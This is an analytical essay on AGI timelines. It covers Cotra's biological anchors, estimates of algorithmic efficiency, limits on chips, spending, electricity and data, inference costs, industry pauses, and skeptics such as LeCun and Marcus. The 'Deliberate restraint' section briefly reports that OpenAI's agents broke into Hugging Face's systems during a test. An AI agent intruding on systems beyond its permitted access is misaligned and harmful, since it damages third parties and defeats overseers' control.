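Dividing 10⁴¹ by 5×10²⁶ gives 2×10¹⁴, a gap of 14.3 factors of ten. The time needed to close it depends on how fast training compute grows and how fast efficiency improves. The table below assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. Its last column covers the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted most heavily and which has a gap of 7.8 factors of ten. All dates count from September 2025.

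| Efficiency improves each year by | Effective compute grows by | Evolution anchor reached | Medium-horizon anchor reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5x | in 20 years (2046) | in 11 years (2036) |
| 3x | 15x | in 12 years (2037) | in 7 years (2032) |
| 6x | 30x | in 10 years (2035) | in 5 years (2030) |

If growth held steady at tenfold a year, close to Crox's figure, the evolution gap would take about 14 years to close. Closing it by the end of 2036 would require growth of at least eighteenfold a year.

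These sums count efficiency gains only from 2025, but Cotra's figures are for the methods of 2020. Gains of threefold a year would already have cut the requirement by 2.4 factors of ten in those five years, which moves the evolution date in the middle row two years earlier, to 2035. But researchers measure efficiency mostly on systems like today's language models, and nobody knows whether the gains would carry over to a search that resembles natural selection. Cotra allowed for only five factors of ten of improvement on the evolution anchor by 2100.

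*Simplified bio anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* leaves efficiency out altogether, and there is a case for doing so. The method's core assumption is that AI companies won't be much worse than nature at turning computation into intelligence. That is most believable of companies that have as much computation as nature used and have learned to use it. On this view, only the top row counts, and the evolution anchor stays out of reach until the 2040s.

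Limits on money and electricity may prevent the growth that all three rows assume. In the fastest row, the training run of 2035 would use about 3×10³³ FLOP, which would cost around $500 trillion at Cotra's projected prices, several times the world's annual output. Even the medium-horizon run of 2030 in that row would cost more than a trillion dollars, well above her limit of 1% of the largest economy. Either chips would have to become cheaper much faster than she assumed, or more of the growth would have to come from efficiency. The table therefore gives the dates that follow if recent growth continues, and its evolution column looks out of reach by 2036 without a large change in how AI is made.

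### Can brains tell us anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs can't be used to estimate how much a computer would need, or when AGI will arrive. The ratio between the two amounts depends on the algorithm, which nobody has yet.

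Alexander explained the point with examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute. Cars don't move by contracting leg muscles. A telescope forms images much as an eye does, but the two differ so much in scale that comparing them is useless for predicting either. A researcher trying out ideas in a laboratory has even less in common with nematodes eating each other. (Alexander's two posts give evolution's total as 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁵ FLOP; Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.)

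Yudkowsky also argues that such estimates have a poor record. "It's never worked. It's never going to work", he tells an imaginary Open Philanthropy. He adds that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. Moravec's 1976 forecast, which was wrong by decades, supports his argument.

Cotra did have some evidence that the ratio isn't arbitrary. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. But the investigation was brief, and a pattern in energy use and manufacturing costs may not hold for intelligence. Yudkowsky's objection weakens the lifetime and evolution anchors most, because they convert a biological total directly into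 an estimate of training compute. It weakens the neural-network anchors less, because most of their formula comes from measurements of real networks, although the model's size is still based on the brain.

If the anchors provide no information about dates, however, they can't show that AGI is far off either. Yudkowsky himself expected it sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would find a better approach long before brute force became affordable.

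Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. He concedes that AI almost certainly won't come from one enormous run of blind trial and error, and that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle. Suitable training data may be very hard to get, or a breakthrough may make most of the computation unnecessary. He still finds the method useful for setting limits on what a reasonable person can believe. If there is enough computing power by 2060 for almost any training run that seems necessary, and researchers have had 40 years to deal with everything else, a very low probability of success by 2060 needs a special explanation.

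He put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%. He put it at 50% by 2060, considering anything from 25% to 75% defensible, and at about two in three by 2100.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about whether ample computing power makes success likely even when nobody knows what algorithm will work. The history of neural networks gives Karnofsky some support. Epoch AI notes that many ideas now in use were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. His upper limit for 2036 has less support. He thought better estimates of the growth rates would not radically change the picture, but Crox's figures moved the central date of Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's arithmetic alone no longer justifies a probability below 50% for 2036, though a reader may still have other good reasons for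 one.

### The missing environment

Using the evolution anchor as an upper limit assumes that as much computation as evolution used would be enough. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that Cotra counted only the computation inside animals' nervous systems, and that engineers would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere thinks this could add many factors of ten to the estimate.

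How much simulating the surroundings adds depends on how much detail the animals need. Cotra's total allows 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's nervous system. If each worm also needs surroundings as detailed as a modest graphics card can produce, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total becomes ten million times higher, at 10⁴⁸ FLOP. At fifteenfold yearly growth, that moves the date from 2037 to 2043. But if only the human-sized animals need detailed surroundings, ten billion much better graphics cards would be enough, and would add less than Cotra's original total.

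The computation inside the animals is less of a problem. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* uses the energy that animals consume to calculate upper limits of 2×10⁴⁰ and 6×10⁴⁰ FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. The environment is therefore the larger uncertainty, and it can only raise the total, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper limit for actually rerunning evolution. According to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Sempere's post, the objection mostly doesn't apply to the other anchors, because they assume training material like today's, such as stored text, which takes almost no computation to supply.

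### What the anchors can still do

Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure years ago. Google's PaLM used about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and the larger run, at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, used as much computation as 500 human lifetimes. With threefold yearly gains in efficiency since 2020, the larger run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, which also exceeds the adjusted figure of 10²⁸. It did not produce undisputed AGI, so present methods don't learn as efficiently as a child does, at least not across the whole range of human abilities. Cotra expected this and gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure does little to weaken her forecast.

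Alexander also treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is the time it takes to judge a change during training, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. If a model trained mostly on quick feedback can do an hour's work, that is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training can teach longer tasks. The short-horizon median is also 10³¹ FLOP, still a hundred times more than 10²⁹.

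Cotra therefore gives most of the weight to amounts of computation that nobody has tried. If effective compute keeps growing at roughly its recent pace, AI companies will pass the short-horizon figure before 2030 and the medium-horizon figure in the early 2030s. If growth slows sharply, they won't reach the higher anchors until after 2036. This makes the method a fair way to judge whether a shortage of computing power is likely to hold AGI back, but it is poor at predicting whether AGI will arrive once there is enough.

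Forecasters now have better evidence for that than they had in 2020. A commenter in *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* points out that the brain used to be the only intelligent system available for comparison. Today researchers can directly measure how abilities grow with resources in AI systems that are near or above the human level at many skills. Where those measurements conflict with an estimate based on worms, the measurements should carry more weight.

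## Measuring what design and scale each contribute, and whether they can continue

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors to estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation and companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, which together give the growth in training compute. Algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold a year, so the product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten.

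Measured in logarithms, better hardware accounts for 17% of that growth, larger spending for 38% and better methods for 45%. Scale, which combines hardware and spending, has therefore contributed slightly more than design, at 55%. But the threefold yearly gain in efficiency from better methods is the least certain of the three estimates. If methods improve sixfold a year, design's share rises to 58%, and if they improve tenfold, it rises to 64%.

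### How researchers estimate efficiency

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity from the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Early estimates suggested that design and hardware were about equally important. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem, in which better algorithms brought 50% to 100% as much improvement as better hardware.

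For language models, the usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a statistical model to systems from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x. He also concedes that the study was seriously flawed in assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that this assumption could have made the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

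Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled another difficulty, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. They put 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, onto one scale with the formula

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as *C* passes *D*. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two that never took the same test. To separate methods from scale, they then assumed that

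*C* = *k* × log(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, because the models within each family share a recipe and differ mainly in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

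That result is very sensitive to *k*, which comes from only twelve models, all made by one company. Using Llama 2 alone gives a 4x improvement, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The full range runs from 1x (no improvement) to 50x. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

The same work separates the contributions of design and scale fairly directly. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With no extra training compute, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of that gain. But Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units for that figure, so design may have contributed anything from a fifth to nine-tenths.

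The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls after somebody has first reached it. They come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). For each level, Scher drew a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's own weights falls about 60-fold. The individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and each passes through only a handful of models. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

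Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often train on the output of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute already spent on the larger model.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that companies may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift costs from training to use. But the commenter's own forecast for the next year implied a drop of about 13-fold, so the disagreement was more about the method than the result.

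| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x or about 60x |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10x (2x to 50x) |

The estimates for leading models matter more for predicting when AGI will arrive, because someone has to build it before others can catch up. Most are between threefold and tenfold, with very wide margins of error.

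### Where the gains come from

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with what engineers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that pace the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Yet, as Epoch AI points out, the two designs don't look that different.

The 2024 study by Ho and others implied a 22,000-fold algorithmic improvement between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for these gains by experiment. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together gave a 7.9x gain over an LSTM, the standard kind of network for language before the transformer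 arrived in 2017, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100x.

They then tested whether the advantage grows with scale. They define *f*(*C*) as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed, so the new method with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP does as well as the old one with *C* FLOP. If *f* is constant, an idea saves a student with one chip the same proportion of compute as it saves OpenAI. It was not constant between the LSTM and the transformer, which was about eight times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. If the trend is extended to about 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 though far below the largest, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of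 352.

The other large gain came from a 2022 finding that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. They had been putting too much of their extra compute into size. The finding is known as Chinchilla, after the model that demonstrated it, and applying it gave a 3.7x gain at the same scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360x, and these two changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. Transformers with and without the later refinements improved with compute at almost the same rate.

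The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in a slope would change the figures a lot, and LSTMs might do better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers. But a separate review supports the general pattern. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

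Scale-dependence also makes the phrase "rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who treats the 63% as a measure of inventiveness is crediting design with growth that came from larger computers.

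Better data is the other main explanation. Beren Millidge argued for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Patel and Han combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Together the gains came to 1.57x a year, about half the usual figure.

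Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to store poor text along with good. They also think many new recipes were useful mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't count as a saving in compute. Choosing data is engineering too, so their result doesn't shift credit from design to scale. But it suggests that much of the design work has been sorting and filtering text, rather than the sudden insights that the comparison with evolution brings to mind.

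### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a related conclusion from the field's history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers kept building human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but the programs later lost to general methods, mainly search and learning, that could use more computing power. He called the lesson bitter because researchers want their own understanding of a problem to matter most.

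The transformer fits this account well, since its main advantage over the LSTM is that it gains more from extra compute. But design still matters under Sutton's lesson. If the extrapolation is right, a company that had stayed with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match a typical transformer of 2023, and the gap would have been wider for the largest models. Engineers' foresight seems to have helped mostly when they chose methods that scale, and those choices were rare.

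Sutton's argument also depended on computation continuing to get cheaper. If good designs help only at scale, a limit on compute also limits what design can contribute. Existing methods stop becoming more useful, and researchers find it harder to discover new ones because they can't run the large experiments that separate good ideas from bad. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough training compute to use it.

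The real limit is probably looser than that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this is a gain of two to five times a year at a fixed scale. He also notes a recent year in which AI improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains that more easily than scale does. Some of this improvement may come from distilling larger models, which doesn't help the company that has to train the largest one.

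### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this dependence into dates. They used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and the algorithmic part *A* improves according to

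d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A positive β means new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. Training compute and experimental compute have grown together, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

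They then used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay at 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and so has more growth left when the slowdown begins.

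Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. It roughly did, with some levelling off at the top, which they acknowledge is only modest support. Their larger assumption is that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, which rules out any acceleration from AI doing the research. Their projected dates are also outdated, because horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the trend used in the projection. The link between a compute slowdown and slower progress in methods doesn't depend on those dates.

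### Chips, money and power

Chips are already scarce. In his July 2026 review of the evidence, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Yet the cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December. Over the previous decade, the price of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30% a year.

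Wiblin attributes the shortage to the machines that print chips, which are so complex that their number grows by only 20% a year. If supply triples while the number of machines grows by 20%, the remaining factor of 2.5 has to come from better chips, more output from each machine, and a one-time transfer of capacity from making chips for phones and other products.

Money looks less likely to run out in the next year or two. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in AI at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and estimates that the data centres must earn about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so the growth didn't come from selling at a loss.

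But even if AI turns out to be extremely profitable, spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year and will have to slow well before 2036. At that rate, $600 billion would become about $23 trillion in 2030 and $59 trillion in 2031, nearly twice the current annual output of the United States.

Electricity sets a similar limit. If the energy used per operation falls as fast as the price per operation, power use will grow in line with spending. A company that needs one gigawatt today, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would then need 39 gigawatts in four years, or about 1% of the world's electricity. In ten years it would need almost three times what the world now generates. A large data centre also takes a year or more to build, and new power stations and transmission lines often take several, so decisions made now will determine much of the capacity available around 2030.

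Genewein and colleagues think the recent pace might continue until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They also say the present approach may reach its limits by then. The estimates of what design and scale each contribute matter most after 2030. The table shows how much effective compute would grow in the six years to the end of 2036 if spending stopped growing at the end of 2030 but hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year.

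| After 2030 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Total growth, 2030–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing 2.5x a year | 11.25x | 2 million-fold |
| Spending is flat, methods still improve 3x a year | 4.5x | 8,300-fold |
| Spending is flat, methods slow in proportion to compute | 2.1x | 86-fold |

The last row applies Whitfill and colleagues' rule. The growth rate of compute falls to about 31% of what it was, so the yearly gain from better methods falls from 3x to 1.4x. The 2025 gap to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was 7.8 factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030, the middle row closes that gap around the end of 2034, and the last row narrowly fails to close it by the end of 2036. (This leaves out efficiency gains between 2020 and 2025, which would bring both dates forward.)

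Flat spending is a pessimistic assumption, since revenue may well keep rising. Even so, inputs will probably grow fastest before about 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, each later year probably adds less to its chances, unless AI speeds up the research.

### Data

Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of the web. Companies can choose from it more carefully, but only up to a point, and people write less new text each year than the web already holds. The main alternative is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Patel and Han didn't test it, and they consider how far it can replace human writing a crucial question.

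Reinforcement learning relies less on stored text, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in software and mathematics. For most other jobs, one worry is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people at work, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and several other shortages would slow rapid progress without stopping it. That conclusion is reasonable for fields where AI can practise, but less secure for work whose results take months to appear, since faster computers do little to shorten the wait.

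Reinforcement learning is also using up its room to grow quickly. Companies at first used far less compute for it than for pretraining, so they could scale it up rapidly without larger data centres. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, estimates in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* that it could grow about tenfold before matching pretraining, and then tenfold again with compute that companies already had. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total supply of compute.

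This shift helps explain why the largest pretraining runs stopped growing for a time. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as earlier models and disappointed many people. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that its reception strengthened doubts inside AI companies about scaling, but argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over.

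### Do better results only cost more to run?

Ord also doubts that recent progress is as cheap as it looks. Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate text, and a company pays for that computation every time somebody uses the model, but pays for training only once. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he points out that METR's charts show AI agents completing increasingly long tasks but leave out what the work costs. According to a summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he suspects the cost may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks. If so, part of the trend comes from higher spending, and the trend will slow once AI work costs as much as human work.

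Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that running a model for longer is often the more efficient way to get a better answer, but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so what is expensive at first soon becomes affordable. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that support this, one that the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another of 13-fold. Epoch AI also argues that there is too little data to support Ord's view that reinforcement learning scales badly.

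Falling prices don't fully resolve Ord's concern, because the most advanced systems could still get more expensive relative to people with each generation. Anders Cairns Woodruff tested this for Redwood Research by comparing the cost of AI work with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. He found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost, measured at each model's 50% time horizon, had not risen from one leading model to the next. He then counted only the tasks that AI could finish for at most 1/32 of the human cost, or about $31 for a ten-hour job that a person would do for $1,000. The time horizon still doubled about every three months.

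The dispute is partly about what to compare. Longer tasks cost more whether a person or an AI does them, so the cost per task can rise while the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. Woodruff's comparison with human cost is the better test of whether progress is reaching an economic limit, and his result is evidence against Ord for the software tasks that METR measures. It is weaker evidence about work that AI can barely do. High running costs wouldn't prevent AGI by 2036, since one very expensive system would be enough, but they would make it harder to run the many copies that might speed up further research.

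### Deliberate restraint

In 2026 AI companies also began deliberately delaying some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, as the Associated Press reported, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

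More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement that Wiblin describes as a call for an international effort to develop the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone and that does not by itself slow development.

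A lasting limit on the size of training runs could matter a great deal over ten years, unlike a pause of a few weeks, particularly if better methods also depend on scale. But the limit would have to cover nearly every company able to build AGI, since one system in one laboratory is enough to meet the 2036 test. It would also have to last, because chip factories keep working during a pause. A company that stops training for a year while its data centres grow can restart with a larger run than the one it gave up, so the delay to AGI could be shorter than the pause.

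## Checking whether present designs lack something essential

More compute will not produce AGI if present designs lack an essential ability that compute can't supply. Several well-known researchers believe they do, but disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is an understanding of the physical world, François Chollet the ability to learn a new skill from a few examples, Andrej Karpathy the ability to keep learning after training, and Gary Marcus reliability. Each of these claims can be tested, and AI systems have done very well on some of the tests since 2025.

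### A model of the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative to large language models. In July 2026 he argued that such models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He had been less categorical in June, when he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026).

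Yang (2026) reports his most recent argument, a calculation from November 2026, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence"). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words), or somewhat under 100 terabytes at three bytes per token. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, for a total of 115 terabytes. A four-year-old has therefore taken in as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text.

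The amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, however, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind get none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up with human intelligence. They do touch, hear and move, so some experience of the world may be essential, but the visual data can't be. Companies also train their leading systems on images as well as text, and let them practise tasks with software tools. So even if LeCun is right that text is not enough, present designs may not be a dead end.

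LeCun proposes a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, turns its input into a compact description and predicts only how that description will change. A robot could then compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the best one. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion for this work, but LeCun had given no date for a first model when The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* appeared in March 2026.

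In October, LeCun said that no robot can yet match a ten-year-old at a task neither has trained for, and that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. These can serve as his tests, but they fall outside the 2036 test because both are physical. LeCun grants that AI does well at mathematics and programming. Outside those fields, he says, it replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun calls AI domination of humanity science fiction and rejects calls for a slowdown").

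One of LeCun's older predictions did concern cognitive ability, and it failed. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions a little over a year later. Text evidently contains more indirect information about the physical world than he had assumed, though perhaps not enough to teach a robot to clear a table.

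The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) makes a milder version of his case in a report on the future of AI research. It argues that writers leave out the common sense they expect readers to share, and that a system that only watches can't test its ideas by acting. But in the chapter on robots and other embodied systems, the association also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level machines.

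### Learning quickly and remembering

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its existing knowledge and the amount of practice it gets. By this definition, a high score on a familiar kind of exam is weak evidence of intelligence, since enough practice can produce a high score. Each early ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

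In 2024 Chollet claimed that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that the comment circulated again in October 2026, but it predates the test results described below. In December 2024 Chollet also said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that, but if AI masters successive benchmarks faster and faster, that is evidence that fewer such tasks remain.

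Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is more concerned with memory. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a user can't simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. During a task it can use the text it has been given, called its context, but it starts the next task without that text unless somebody supplies it again.

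Companies get around this by letting models keep notes in files. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferences, but less well for skills that a person builds up over months and can't easily write down. Updating the weights after each job would be closer to how people learn, but a network trained on new material tends to lose some of its old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

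Karpathy's implied test is whether a company would hire an AI system as it would an intern, and whether the system would improve at the job. He thinks the remaining problems are hard but solvable, and his estimate of about a decade is close to the 2036 limit. His doubt therefore counts against claims that AGI is nearly here, but much less against the claim that it will arrive by 2036.

### Reliability

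Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues that language models lack common sense and make errors that no competent person would make. Even small error rates matter in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the system never notices them. A system that checks its own work can do much better, so reliability may improve without a new kind of network.

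Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts, as algebra software does. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027? A bet* (2024) sets out his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-level discovery. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The result won't settle when AGI will arrive, because AI could do eight of the tasks before AGI exists, or fall short in 2027 and still reach AGI in 2030.

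According to Voss, Marcus also points out that the newest models set records on general measures of capability while staying on the existing trend. This is a fair reply to people who say AGI has already arrived. It has little bearing on whether AGI will arrive in the next ten years, because steady progress could reach it without a sudden jump.

### What the AAAI survey measured

Many researchers share these doubts. AAAI surveyed 475 people for its report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position. The report, written by 24 researchers, lists gaps in long-term planning, continual learning, memory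 of past events and causal reasoning.

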